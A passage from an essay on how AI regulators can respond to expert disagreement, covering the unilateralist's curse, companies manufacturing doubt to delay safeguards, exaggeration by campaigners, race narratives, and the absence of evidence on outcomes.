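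False alarms also become more common when several bodies can each act alone, because the most alarmed one decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses how sensible agents can correct for this even without communicating. A careful bidder bids a little less because the winner is often someone who overestimated the prize. Similarly, an agency about to ban a product alone should ask why other agencies with the same evidence have not.

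How strictly to follow this advice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, because applying it to every warning would silence the one person who had understood a new danger. Someone who is alone in wanting a ban has good reason to hesitate, but a person should ask a company a question even if no one else wants to.

### Manufactured disagreement

If regulators respond differently to different kinds of disagreement, interested parties have a reason to create the kind that suits them. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. An AI company that wanted to avoid a safeguard could likewise pay for studies that make a settled question look open.

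In the earlier example, suppose that all independent experts put the probability of the loss of 100 at 20%, and the company produces a study that puts it at 1%. A regulator that gave the two figures equal weight would get 10.5%, or an expected loss of 10.5, so it would still buy the safeguard for 10. A regulator that ran a test whenever experts disagreed might delay buying the safeguard, which is what the company wanted. In this respect, a regulator that responds to disagreement is easier to manipulate than one that simply averages the estimates.

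The best defence is to keep the safeguard in place during the test, so the company gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. The regulator can also require each side to state in advance which results would change its estimate. If a side can't name any, its disagreement probably isn't factual. Separately reporting the estimates of experts with no financial interest in the answer also helps, though it won't remove every bias.

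Campaigners can exaggerate too. Ten articles may all describe one incident, so a regulator should count separate incidents and trace each report to its source.

Convincing officials that a policy is unlikely can even make it unlikely. Ojanen and colleagues observe that leading AI companies often cite a race to argue for limiting oversight. If officials come to believe that no rival country would ever accept common rules, they may stop trying to agree on any, and experts will then be right to call such rules unlikely. But the rivalry between the US and China is real, so officials can't dismiss the obstacle just because companies benefit from it. They can ask which rules each government has actually refused, and on what terms it might accept them.

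### No record of results

Nobody seems to have compared regulators who respond to disagreement in this way with regulators who work from a single ranking. The case for the five responses rests on reasoning and a few small studies, none of which followed a decision through to its consequences.

Most of the short-term questions in the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, which will show whether the sceptics or the concerned group understood the near future better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100. It will also be possible to check the European panel's expectations about global governance, if someone first decides what counts as "robust".

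Regulators could start collecting better evidence now by recording, for each decision, which pattern of disagreement they saw, what they did about it, what they expected to find, and by when. After a few dozen decisions, an outside reviewer could check how often a test changed a policy, how many triggers led to a worthwhile review, and whether finding an obstacle helped anyone remove it. The records could show that a regulator kept paying for tests whose results it ignored, though not whether regulators had prevented a catastrophe.
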